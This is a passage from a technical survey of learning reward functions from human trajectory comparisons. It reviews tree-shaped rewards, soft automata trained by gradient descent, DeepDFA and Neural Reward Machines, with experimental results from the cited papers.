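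An analyst can run the search from many starting tables and check whether the best runs agree. Automata that differ only in the names of their states become identical, and so easy to count, if the states are renumbered in the order in which a fixed sweep through the labels reaches them. Agreement is some evidence that the search has worked, though all the runs may have stopped at the same local optimum. A stronger check is to simulate answers from a known automaton and run the search on them. If the search returns a lower score than the known automaton has, it needs more starts or better proposals. If it returns a different automaton with an equal or higher score, more searching won't help, and the analyst needs more comparisons or better-chosen ones.

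## What happened when tree-shaped reward functions were fitted to comparisons?

No one has published a test of the alternating search on trajectory comparisons, but researchers have fitted decision trees, a simpler kind of reward function, to them. A reward tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the altitude below 50?", to each step of a trajectory. The answers lead to a leaf, an endpoint with its own reward. Like an automaton, a reward tree combines a discrete structure, here the tests, with real-valued rewards. If the count vector lists how many steps end in each leaf, the return is again the dot product of rewards and counts. Some researchers have fitted these trees by discrete search and others by gradient descent, so trees provide the closest available evidence on how both approaches work with comparisons.

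Trees have no memory, though. A tree evaluates one step at a time, so a tree whose only inputs are labels is equivalent to a one-state automaton and can't distinguish "k t" from "t k". A tree could represent the task if someone added "key held" to the description of every step, but that person would have worked out by hand what has to be remembered.

### Spreading a return over the steps

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced the first method for learning reward trees from comparisons. Fitting the tests and the rewards together was computationally intractable, so they divided the problem into four stages:

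1. Estimate one return for each whole trajectory from the comparisons, ignoring what happens inside it. They used Thurstone's model, which replaces the logistic curve with the similar curve of the normal distribution.
2. Divide each trajectory's return equally among its steps. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that end in it.
3. Grow the tree by repeatedly adding the test that most reduces the variance of the shares within leaves. This is the standard algorithm for regression trees, so fast software for it already exists.
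4. Prune the tree by removing tests, and keep the size with the lowest sum of the error on the comparisons and a penalty for each leaf.

Write gᵢ for the estimated return of trajectory i, Tᵢ for its length and nᵢₗ for the number of its steps in leaf l. The reward of leaf l is then

rₗ = Σᵢ nᵢₗ (gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢₗ.

This average is biased, even with perfect data. Suppose an analyst knows the exact return of all 27 label sequences of length three and applies the formula to the transitions of the key-and-treasure automaton. It gives 0.42 for the treasure with the key, 0.14 for picking up the first key and 0.08 for doing nothing while holding it. The true values are 1, 0 and 0. The formula credits a step for rewards earned at other steps in the same trajectory, and steps taken while holding the key tend to occur in good trajectories. An ordinary linear regression on the same 27 returns would recover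 the true rewards exactly.

Bewley and Lecue tried least squares regression for the leaf rewards, but it gave extreme values to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories visited, sometimes for a single step. Rare transitions cause the same problem in an automaton. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, but they don't mention one in their account of the failed attempts. They also tried TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to rate video game players from team results, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. It gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree. But they had to rerun it from scratch for every candidate test, which took seconds each time, so they couldn't use it while growing a tree.

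### What people's answers produced

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, reaching food in a maze while avoiding lava, and driving a car around obstacles to a goal. They used each task's true reward function to answer 600 comparisons per task. Agents trained on the resulting tree-shaped rewards matched or nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward.

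Next, 62 people each rated ten pairs of videos per task on a scale from 0 to 10. The trees fitted to the 620 answers for each task worked almost as well as before for the pendulum and the spacecraft, but failed for the maze and the car. In the maze, the tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third, because most recorded trajectories that got that far went on to the food. The agent therefore learned to get through most of the maze but had no reason to continue to the food.

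The car's tree rewarded facing away from the goal when the car was far from it. Successful cars often turned away at first to get around an obstacle, while unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and spent many steps stuck. Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, meaning that the tree rewards something that merely accompanies success. Dividing the return equally makes the problem worse, but a better fit alone wouldn't fix it if that behaviour and success rarely occur apart in the recorded trajectories. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* responds to the problem by asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

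When the trajectories come from an agent that is still learning, the timing of the comparisons also matters. Bewley and Lecue, with one of them answering, first stopped updating the tree after 100 episodes. The agent kept improving on the learned reward while its true performance fell. Spreading the same number of answers over 300 episodes in the maze and 190 for the spacecraft brought performance close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. The evidence is thin, with one participant and one run per setting, but the later answers could plausibly have corrected behaviour that the early tree had encouraged.

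Bewley and Lecue also doubt that people add up the value of each step. A person may judge a trajectory by what nearly happened, or by what seems likely to happen next. A reward automaton can represent some effects of order, but it too has difficulty accounting for judgments based on events that never appear in the trajectory.

### From variance to prediction error

*Reward Learning with Trees*, a refinement from the same year, replaced the variance criterion because it is only loosely related to the comparisons. For example, a test that separates disastrous flights from merely poor ones can reduce the variance a lot even if the tree already ranks all pairs of those flights correctly. The new criterion is the number of comparisons that the tree puts in the wrong order, and the method adds whichever test reduces that number most. The tree stops growing when no single test reduces the number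 or when it reaches a size limit.

The researchers also tried choosing tests by likelihood, but dropped this because it took far more computation and overfitted more easily. They don't explain the overfitting, but a likely reason is that the likelihood also rises when a test widens the gap between two trajectories that the tree already ranks correctly, so there is nearly always another test that would raise it. Choosing an automaton by maximum likelihood always favors adding another state for much the same reason.

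This experiment doesn't show that automata should avoid the likelihood too, because its leaf rewards were still averages of equal shares, not the rewards that maximise the likelihood. The synthetic answers in the main experiments also contained no errors, so there were no proportions such as 73% or 88% for a likelihood to use. In the previous section's example with two questions, the eight best tables and the 24 tables in the next group all predict the majority answer to both questions. Each table gets 39 of the 200 answers wrong, but the log-likelihoods of the two groups differ by 3.7.

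An error count also has flat stretches. If two tests together would correct many comparisons but neither corrects any alone, growth stops too early.

The refinement also regrew the tree from a single leaf each time new answers arrived. The original method had kept growing the existing tree, and its pruning removed the most recent tests first, so a poor test near the top, chosen when there were few comparisons, was the last to be removed. The researchers found that this locked the tree into poor early solutions. With regrowth, the tests still became stable over time, because each new batch of answers changed the data less than the one before.

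### The aircraft experiments

The researchers tested these changes in a simple flight simulator with three tasks. In Follow, a jet turns to fly in formation with another jet. In Chase, it keeps an erratically moving jet in sight without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway. Each step had 30 features, including distance, altitude and roll angle, and each flight lasted at most 20 or 25 steps.

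For each task, the method used 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. A program answered the comparisons using a reward function the researchers had written, which served as the true reward. The baseline was a neural network with three layers of 256 units, trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. Each score below is how far the trained agent fell short of an agent that planned with the true reward, divided by how far random behaviour fell short. A score of 0 matches planning with the true reward, 1 matches random behaviour, and a negative score means the learned reward worked better than the true one.

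| Task | Neural network | Tree grown by error count | Tree grown by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

These are medians. The trees had around 20 leaves, and those grown by error count did better on every task, though only slightly on Land. The network did better still. Its largest lead over the trees was on Follow, whose true reward is a weighted sum of three features. This is probably because a tree can only approximate a slope in steps, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

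On Follow and Land, the trees grown by error count ordered more of the comparisons correctly than the networks did, but agents trained on the trees performed worse. Predicting choices and producing good behaviour are different goals, so they have to be measured separately.

Neither kind of model performed much worse when it was fitted to only a quarter of the comparisons, or when up to about 20% of the answers were wrong.

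*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the same tasks and table of scores to an aviation audience, so it isn't an independent replication. It also has no human answers, and lists a study with real aviation experts as future work.

Both papers examine one tree for Chase, chosen because its agent performed best. The tree had 17 leaves and included a test for the altitude limit of 50, and its agent went below that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The researchers traced the low reward below the limit to 49 comparisons between a flight that went below it and one that visited the neighbouring leaf. The flight that stayed above the limit won all 49.

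The tree also had visible faults. The true reward favours a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the smallest distance threshold in any of the tree's tests was 43.3. Some tests used features that don't appear in the true reward. One leaf contained a single step from a good flight and gave it a high reward, although the jet was then far from its target. Someone reading the tree can find such a leaf and delete it, which would be much harder with a network.

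### Training the tests by gradient descent

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the staged search with gradient descent. Each test in their tree gives a step a probability of going left or right instead of choosing one direction. For a step with features x, a test with weights v and offset b sends it left with probability σ(κ(v · x + b)), where κ sets how close the probabilities are to 0 and 1. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, and the step's reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

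Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so a program can sum the soft rewards over each trajectory, put the two returns into the Bradley-Terry loss, and adjust the tests and leaf rewards together. Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. One learns probabilities over a fixed list of rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other learns a single number between a given minimum and maximum.

A weighted average over all the leaves is hard to read, so they also tested an "argmax" version of each trained tree, which gives a step the reward of its most probable leaf. When rewards come from a fixed list, it uses that leaf's most probable reward. This can change the predicted choices. Suppose a tree has one test and two leaves, with rewards of 1 and 0. One trajectory has ten steps that each reach the first leaf with probability 0.6, and another has ten steps that each reach it with probability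 0.55. The soft returns are 6 and 5.5, so with β = 1 the soft tree predicts that 62% of people prefer the first trajectory. The argmax tree gives both trajectories a return of 10 and predicts 50%.

The most probable leaf can also differ from the one reached by taking the more probable branch at each test. If the top test sends a step left with probability 0.6 and the next test on that side is evenly split, both leaves on the left have probability 0.3. A leaf on the right that receives 95% of the remaining 0.4 has probability 0.38, so it is the most probable leaf, but taking the more probable branch at the top test leads left.

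### Soft and argmax results

Kalra and Brown tested three kinds of environment. In CartPole, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. In the digit grids, an agent moves between images of handwritten digits, and each digit's value is its reward. The third kind is the Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider. Programs supplied the preferences for CartPole and the grids, and the Atari preferences came from an existing dataset.

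| Environment and measure | Soft tree | Argmax tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, score out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0–3, % of best possible return | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0–9, % of best possible return | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout, game score | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Breakout with routing penalty, game score | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, game score | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |
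| Beam Rider with routing penalty, game score | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

All of these scores measure agents trained on the learned reward. The CartPole trees had leaves with a fixed list of two rewards, and the trees in the other rows had leaves with a single adjustable number. The network's low CartPole score comes partly from three of its ten training runs, in which the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned. The Atari scores leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, because a few very good runs distort the ordinary averages.

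On the digit grids, agents trained with the argmax version earned slightly lower returns than those trained with the soft tree. The drop was usually larger on Atari, where the soft trees were already far behind the network. Kalra and Brown suggest that argmax rewards may be too sparse for an agent to learn from in complex games. That could happen even if the argmax tree described people's preferences well, but on the ten-digit grid it was also much worse at predicting choices. It predicted 81.8% of new comparisons correctly, against 90.8% for the soft tree, a bigger drop than in the agents' returns.

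Sharper probabilities can make a soft tree match its discrete version, but both can still perform poorly. On the digit grids, trees with a fixed list of rewards learned probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the soft and argmax versions led to identical returns. Those returns were only 71.7% and 79.6% of the best possible, well below the results for leaves with an adjustable number. On the four-digit grid, the argmax leaves used only the rewards 0 and 3, although the list also included 1 and 2.

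Some leaves of the Atari trees were also unreachable. In Breakout, each of the two lower tests sent all its steps to one side, so a tree with four leaves used only two. Kalra and Brown added a penalty that pushes each test to send half its steps each way on average. With the penalty, the soft tree's Breakout score more than doubled, but the argmax tree's fell slightly, and both trees did worse on Beam Rider.

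### A missing preference about cart position

In CartPole, the true reward is 1 whenever the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown generated trajectories with random actions and fitted a tree with three tests and four leaves to 2,000 comparisons. Reading the tree shows that its tests depended mostly on the pole's angle and that none captured the limits on the cart's position.

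This is because the comparisons contain little information about the cart's position. Under random actions, the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the edge. The usual test also doesn't reveal the problem, because an agent that keeps the pole up from a central start tends to stay on the track anyway.

To expose the fault, Kalra and Brown started the cart near the edge. Agents trained on the soft and argmax trees scored 8.8 and 7.7 out of 200, those trained on the neural network scored 20.7, and those trained on the true reward scored 172. The tree was as wrong as the network, but someone could see the tree's fault before training an agent. They would need to know that position mattered, though, because a missing test looks the same whether people don't care about a feature or the comparisons didn't cover it.

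Similar faults appeared in the Atari trees. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with missing bricks but did not appear to detect the ball hitting a brick, which is what earns points. One Beam Rider tree gave no reward when an enemy ship exploded, apparently because the explosion's yellow flash also appears when the player loses a life. Agents trained on either the Beam Rider trees or the neural network often hid at the side of the screen and never fired, but the network's fault was not visible in advance.

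### Work since 2025

No reward tree fitted to trajectory comparisons seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though research on the separate parts has continued. Li (2025) trains decision trees to predict which of two answers a language model prefers, using five human ratings of each answer, so there are no trajectories over which to sum rewards. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to choose among readable policies described by a few attributes, so it learns which policy suits a user rather than a reward for each step. Its tests use synthetic answers in two environments.

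Other work could make gradient-trained trees easier to read. Each test in Kalra and Brown's trees weighs many pixels, and they found a tree with 16 leaves hard to interpret. The aircraft trees have about 20 leaves, but each of their tests uses one named feature. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) covers gradient training for trees with single-feature tests. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty to the training loss to make the tests more readable, but its reinforcement learning experiments use only two random seeds. Neither appears to use comparisons.

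### Which lessons apply to automata

The failures caused by the data should also occur with automata. An automaton fitted to the CartPole comparisons would have no more information about the cart's position than the tree did, and causal confusion may be harder to avoid, because an automaton can also reward things that happened before success. Adjustable rewards should still work better than a preset list, as they did for the trees' leaves, and restarting the search when new answers arrive should still help.

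Dividing returns equally is a less useful shortcut for automata than for trees. The 200 aircraft trajectories contain about 4,000 steps, and a tree can test any of 30 features at almost any value, so there are up to 120,000 candidate tests each time it grows. At a hundredth of a second per convex fit, adding one test would take 20 minutes. An automaton with four states and five labels has only 60 ways to redirect a transition, and scoring them all at the same speed would take less than a second. An automaton search can therefore refit the rewards with a convex fit after each change.

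A penalty for uneven routing would also suit an automaton poorly. Some states are rarely visited because the events that lead to them are rare, and forcing the automaton to use all its states equally could destroy the memory required for the task.

The main difference between trees and automata is how errors spread. If a tree sends one step of a 50-step trajectory to the wrong leaf, the other 49 rewards are unaffected. If an automaton fails to move to q1 when the agent picks up the key at step 5, it stays in the wrong state for the remaining 45 steps and gives no reward for any treasure, unless another key appears. Similarly, splitting a leaf divides only that leaf's count, while redirecting one transition can change most of the count vector. Good results with trees therefore don't guarantee good results with automata, for either discrete search or gradient descent.

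A tree has a weaker version of this dependence within a single step, because the top test decides which lower tests the step reaches. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) found that when all the tests in a full tree were trained at once, changes near the top disrupted the tests below. Trees grown one part at a time, given enough tests, came closer to the performance of the controller they were imitating. Both kinds of tree were fitted to a trained controller's decisions, not to comparisons, but the result favours starting with a small automaton and splitting its states rather than training a large one all at once.

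## How can an automaton be trained by gradient descent on comparisons?

Kalra and Brown could train trees by gradient descent because each test in their trees sends a step left or right with some probability. A soft automaton applies the same idea by replacing each entry of the transition table with a probability for every possible next state. A small change in these probabilities changes the returns only slightly, so a program can follow the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss instead of searching through tables.

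### One matrix for each label

For each label a, let T(a) be an n × n matrix. Its entry in row q and column q′ is the probability that the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads a, so each row sums to 1. An ordinary automaton is the special case in which every row contains a single 1. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, used such matrices for rewards that really are random, as in an office where the coffee machine makes unacceptable coffee 10% of the time. (Their method learns from queries and observed rewards, without gradient descent.)

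The belief vector bₜ is a row of n numbers, the probabilities of the automaton's states after step t. It starts as b₀ = (1, 0, …, 0), and each label multiplies it by a matrix:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ T(aₜ).

Let w(a) be the column of rewards for reading a in each state. The expected reward at step t is bₜ₋₁ w(aₜ), and the expected return Ḡ is the sum of these over the trajectory.

Suppose that, partway through training, the key moves the key-and-treasure automaton from q0 to q1 with probability 0.6, the treasure moves it from q0 to q1 with probability 0.1, and the automaton never leaves q1. The treasure gives a reward of 1 in q1, and everything else gives 0.

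| | "k t" | "t k" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief vector at the start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Expected reward for the first label | 0 | 0 |
| Belief vector after the first label | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Expected reward for the second label | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 1, the model predicts that σ(0.6), or 65%, of people prefer "k t". The ordinary automaton predicts 73%.

Gradient descent could push a probability below 0 or above 1, so it acts on unrestricted numbers θ instead. A softmax turns each row of them into probabilities:

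T(a)[q, q′] = exp(θ(a)[q, q′] / τ) / Σⱼ exp(θ(a)[q, j] / τ).

Here τ is the softmax temperature. A high τ makes the probabilities in a row more equal, and a low τ puts nearly all the probability on the largest entry.

### The gradients

If a person prefers A to B, the loss is log(1 + exp(−β[Ḡ(A) − Ḡ(B)])). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard way to train reward models for language models. The loss depends on only one number per trajectory, so a soft automaton can replace the neural network.

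Let p be the predicted probability of the person's answer. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to any parameter is −β(1 − p) times the derivative of Ḡ(A) − Ḡ(B). For a reward, the derivative of Ḡ is

∂Ḡ / ∂w(a)[q] = Σ bₜ₋₁[q], summed over the steps t at which the label is a.

This is the expected number of times the automaton reads a in state q. The gradient therefore has the same form as for a known table, with expected counts in place of counts. If the transition probabilities stay fixed, fitting the rewards is still a convex problem.

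The gradient for the transitions also depends on what happens later in the trajectory. Let vₜ[q] be the expected reward from the steps after t if the automaton is in state q after step t. These values are zero after the last step, and a backward pass computes the others:

vₜ₋₁ = w(aₜ) + T(aₜ) vₜ.

Differentiating the softmax then gives

∂Ḡ / ∂θ(a)[q, j] = (1/τ) Σ bₜ₋₁[q] · T(a)[q, j] · (vₜ[j] − v̄ₜ[q]),

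again summed over the steps at which the label is a. Here v̄ₜ[q] is the average of vₜ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities from q. A preferred trajectory thus makes a transition more probable if it leads to a state in which the rest of that trajectory earns more than average. A rejected trajectory has the opposite effect. The change is small if the automaton was unlikely to be in q, or if the transition already has a probability near 0 or 1.

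Suppose one person in the example chooses "k t". The key transition has probability 0.6, the value of q1 after the first step is 1, and the average value is 0.6, so the derivative is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. One gradient step with β = 1, τ = 1 and a learning rate of 1 raises the key transition's probability from 0.60 to 0.64. It also raises the treasure's reward in q1 from 1 to 1.21 and lowers its reward in q0 from 0 to −0.21. These changes, along with small changes to the key's rewards, raise the predicted preference for "k t" from 65% to 71%. The treasure's transition doesn't change, because the only label that follows it, the k in "t k", had the same reward in both states.

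### Two likelihoods with the same parameters

The 65% prediction comes from applying the logistic function to the difference in expected returns. One could instead suppose that the automaton really moves at random. Each trajectory then has a random run, meaning a sequence of automaton states, and the person compares the returns of the two runs. The probability of an answer is the average choice probability over the possible runs. Writing Δ for the difference in return between the runs, the two likelihoods are

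σ(β E[Δ]) and E[σ(βΔ)].

The likelihood based on the expected return equals the average likelihood when every transition probability is 0 or 1, but the two can otherwise differ substantially. Suppose the difference in return, Δ, is equally likely to be 4 or 0, with β = 1. The expected difference is 2, so the likelihood based on the expected return is σ(2), or 0.88. The average likelihood is the mean of σ(4) and σ(0), or 0.74.

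Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden variables, suits the averaged likelihood because the runs are hidden variables. The first step computes the probability of each run given the person's answer. If the person chose A in this example, the probability that Δ was 4 rises from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or 66%. The second step weights the runs by these probabilities, sets each transition probability to the weighted share of times that the runs use it, and fits the rewards by weighted logistic regression on the runs' count vectors. The two steps then repeat.

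The first step takes a lot of computation. In a hidden Markov model, where each step produces its own observation, a program can sum over all runs efficiently by going through the sequence once in each direction. Here, an answer depends on the totals of two runs, so the program would also have to keep track of every total that a run could have reached. There are few possible totals if rewards are small whole numbers, but there may be very many if rewards can be any real numbers. Sampling some of the runs is then more practical.

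The expected-return likelihood averages the returns before applying the logistic function, so there is no hidden run to infer. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in neural networks, is enough to train it. The forward and backward passes need about n² multiplications per step, so this likelihood is easier to start with.

The weakness of the expected-return likelihood is that larger rewards can make up for uncertain transitions. If Δ is equally likely to be 8 or 0, this likelihood gives a probability of 98%, which fits nearly unanimous answers well even though the automaton takes the right path only half the time. The averaged likelihood gives 75%, and no reward can raise it above that, so fitting unanimous answers requires more certain transitions.

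But fitting with the averaged likelihood can produce a random automaton when it is people's choices that are inconsistent. If 73 of 100 people choose "k t", an automaton that moves to q1 with probability 0.46 and gives a very large reward there fits as well as the correct one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the reward as random, and derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

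### DeepDFA

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) presents the best-tested method for training soft automata, but the method learns from strings with accept/reject labels, not from comparisons or rewards. Its belief vector works as described above, but each state has a probability of accepting instead of a reward. The output is the probability that the automaton accepts after the last symbol, and training minimises the cross-entropy between this probability and the label.

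Both the transition probabilities and the acceptance probabilities use a temperature. It starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 0.999 after each pass through the data. A low starting temperature can prevent learning. After training, the program extracts the automaton using a temperature of 0.00001, at which nearly every row has one entry close to 1. Hopcroft's algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

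The temperature decayed only mildly during training, which lasted at most 200 passes (0.999²⁰⁰ is about 0.82). Dividing θ by 0.82 increases the gaps between its entries by only 22%, so most of the sharpening must have come from θ itself growing. Umili and Capobianco observed that the soft and discrete versions began to have the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8. But equal accuracy on accept/reject labels is a weaker condition than equal returns, because a probability can change a lot without crossing 50%.

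The researchers first tested DeepDFA on the Tomita languages, seven benchmark problems over two symbols whose automata have two to five states. Training strings had up to 30 symbols and test strings had 90. DeepDFA classified every test string correctly and found the right number of states for all seven languages, although five of the test sets contained only 20 strings each. It did equally well after the researchers flipped 1% of the training labels. On one language, it reached 100% accuracy even with 15% of labels flipped.

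The researchers also generated larger automata at random. One baseline used a SAT solver to find the smallest automaton consistent with every label. Another trained a recurrent neural network and extracted an automaton from it. The table gives accuracy on test strings and the average number of states found.

| Target automaton | DeepDFA | SAT solver | Extraction from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
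| 10 states, 2 symbols | 100%, 8.0 states | 100%, 7.8 states | 99.9%, 16 states |
| 20 states, 3 symbols | 99.9%, 18.7 states | 100%, 18.4 states | 69.5%, 390 states |
| 30 states, 3 symbols | 100%, 28.0 states | out of memory | 61.7%, 373 states |
| 10 states, 2 symbols, 1% flipped | 93.6%, 11.5 states | out of memory | 98.4%, 132 states |
| 20 states, 3 symbols, 1% flipped | 96.0%, 34.9 states | out of memory | 66.2%, 420 states |
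| 30 states, 3 symbols, 1% flipped | 98.7%, 55.1 states | out of memory | 60.4%, 339 states |

With correct labels, the SAT solver did as well as DeepDFA or slightly better until the targets became too large for it. On the 20-state automata with three symbols, it took 857 seconds and DeepDFA took 55. It failed when even 1% of the labels were wrong, because it searched for an automaton that fit the wrong labels too. On the seven Tomita languages with flipped labels, it found automata for only two, and these had 10 and 12 states when 3 and 2 were enough. This is a good reason to use gradient descent on human answers, which contain far more than 1% noise, though an alternating search with a likelihood also tolerates errors.

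The clean results for DeepDFA and network extraction include only the best five of ten runs, while the noisy results average all ten. The drop in DeepDFA's accuracy may therefore come partly from including its worse runs. It is better to train such a model several times and keep the run that best predicts held-out data.

The rise in the number of states is more worrying. With 1% of labels flipped, DeepDFA learned automata with 55 states on average for the 30-state targets with three symbols, so it probably used some of the extra states to fit the flipped labels.

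Umili and Capobianco compared DeepDFA with an earlier, similar network that has no temperature. The earlier network finished within two hours only on the smallest random automata. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in a second paper called *DeepDFA*, extend the model to Moore machines with more than two outputs. They use it mainly to build a known automaton into a larger neural network, so their results provide little evidence about learning an automaton from data.

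### Neural Reward Machines

Neural Reward Machines, which Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) introduced in *Neural Reward Machines*, apply the same mathematics to rewards. The original version starts with a known automaton and learns to recognise the labels. A neural network looks at the agent's position, or at an image of the scene, and outputs a probability for each label. The belief vector then averages over the labels as well as the states:

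bₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a) bₜ₋₁ T(a),

where pₜ(a) is the network's probability that step t has label a. The machine has its rewards on states and outputs a probability for each value in a fixed list of rewards. Training compares these probabilities with the reward that the agent observed at every step, so the data are observed rewards.

Umili and colleagues tested this on a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. Some tasks required the agent to visit items, sometimes in a set order, and others also required it to avoid certain items. Agents using the method earned nearly as much reward as agents that knew the labels, and generally much more than agents that used a recurrent network for memory. The paper describes the case closest to fitting a reward automaton, where the labels are known and the transitions and rewards are unknown, but leaves it for future work.

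*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) removes the need for the remaining prior knowledge by learning the labels, transitions and rewards together, again from the reward observed at each step. It applies a softmax with a fixed temperature of 0.5 to all three. As an agent explores, the program periodically trains the machine on the recorded episodes, and the agent's policy receives the belief vector as an extra input.

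The researchers tried eight tasks in two versions of the grid, one with positions and one with images, and ran each method five times per task. They gave the machine either 5 or 30 states, which made little difference. Agents with the machine generally earned more reward than agents with a recurrent network, especially on the tasks with items to avoid. The researchers attribute the larger advantage on those tasks to the immediate negative reward for touching a forbidden item, which makes it easier to tell which step caused the penalty.

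These results show that the belief vector is useful to an agent as memory. They don't show that the method recovered the right automaton, because the researchers report the rewards that agents earned during training and not the transitions that the machine learned. A temperature of 0.5 also doesn't force the transitions close to 0 or 1, so a good belief vector could come from a machine that has no clear discrete counterpart. The researchers also gave the model the true number of labels, which they list as a limitation. (The learned labels have no names, so someone would still have to work out what each one means.)

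*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) also uses Neural Reward Machines to learn labels, with observed rewards as the training signal.

### Learning from an expert's actions

Some of the strongest recent evidence comes from training on demonstrations. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained soft automata that do arithmetic by moving around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The demonstrations recorded what an expert program read, wrote and did at each step, but not its internal state. One version uses a softmax, as DeepDFA does, to keep its matrix entries as probabilities.

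Five of nine softmax models trained on 25 to 75 additions of binary numbers with at most three digits passed tests on 5,000-digit numbers. All five had 22 or 33 states, while the three models with 11 states, the same number as the expert, failed. The results for binary multiplication were similar. Five of six models with two or three times the expert's 32 states succeeded, and none with exactly 32 did. Extra states therefore seem to make a solution easier to find, even when a smaller automaton could represent it.

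Papazov and colleagues sharpen the probabilities in a separate stage after training. They add a penalty of 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ² for each set of probabilities p and gradually increase its weight. The penalty is 0.48 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, about 0.10 for 0.95 and 0.05, and 0 when a single next state has probability 1. Unlike lowering the temperature, the penalty is part of the loss, so the other parameters can adjust as the transitions sharpen. They then take the most probable entry of each set and prove that the resulting automata do binary arithmetic correctly on numbers of any length.

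The softmax models failed on decimal addition and multiplication. They couldn't fit even very small training sets, because the probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 early in training and the gradients vanished. Models with unrestricted matrices succeeded on both decimal tasks in some runs, but their hidden vectors aren't probabilities, so reading an automaton from them requires another method.

A good fit also doesn't guarantee the right automaton. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state automaton that matches the expert on every addition of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It was consistent with the training data, and the models with 22 or 33 states were large enough to represent it. Gradient descent still usually found a solution that generalised, though it is unclear why. It would be unwise to rely on this when training on comparisons, because many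 more automata usually fit them equally well.

### Theory on learning automata with networks

Dhayalkar (2025), in *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, proves that networks made of transition matrices can represent any probabilistic automaton. The paper's formal statement about learning is that a trained network can approximate the correct acceptance probabilities as closely as desired on the training strings. This is weaker than its claim that gradient descent can recover an unknown automaton exactly, because the formal statement doesn't cover other strings and different transition matrices can produce the same probabilities.

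In Dhayalkar's experiments, networks trained on accept/reject labels agreed with the true automaton on 100% of test strings for automata with 6 states and 99.8% for automata with 50. But the 50-state task may be easier than it looks, because the transition probabilities were random. After a few symbols, the belief vector probably spreads over most of the states, whatever the string. The acceptance probability would then stay on the same side of 50% for nearly every string, and a model that always gave the same answer could score well.

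*A Constructive Framework for Nondeterministic Automata via Time-Shared, Depth-Unrolled Feedforward Networks* (2025) argues that automata that can be in several states at once can also be learned from accept/reject labels, because the loss gives a useful signal whenever a prediction is wrong and gradient descent minimises the loss. This assumes that training doesn't get stuck, but the softmax models did get stuck on decimal arithmetic.

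*Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) uses a training schedule that may help. Training starts with strings of up to 10 symbols and fairly soft decisions, then moves to 25 and 50 symbols as the decisions are made sharper. With 20,000 labelled strings, the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the harder of two sets of automata. High accuracy doesn't establish that the structure is right, but it would be easy to start with short sequences when training on comparisons too.

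### What comparisons change

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a soft automaton trained on preferences. The closest methods, by Rahmani and Fu and by Hsiung and colleagues, learn automata from comparisons using discrete algorithms. Training a soft automaton on comparisons would probably be harder than training it on labels or observed rewards.

Comparisons make it harder to work out which step mattered, because a single prediction error, 1 − p, scales the updates for every step of both trajectories. Umili and colleagues found that sparse rewards were a problem even without comparisons. In an eight-state machine that rewards only the completion of a task, a failed episode gives the network no information about the labels, and a successful one shows only that the last item was one of three possibilities. They therefore rewarded the agent at each step for progress towards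 the goal.

That remedy can't be used with comparisons, because the progress rewards come from a potential and so cancel whenever both trajectories end in the same automaton state. Comparing a trajectory with a shortened copy of itself would give more information about where the value lies.

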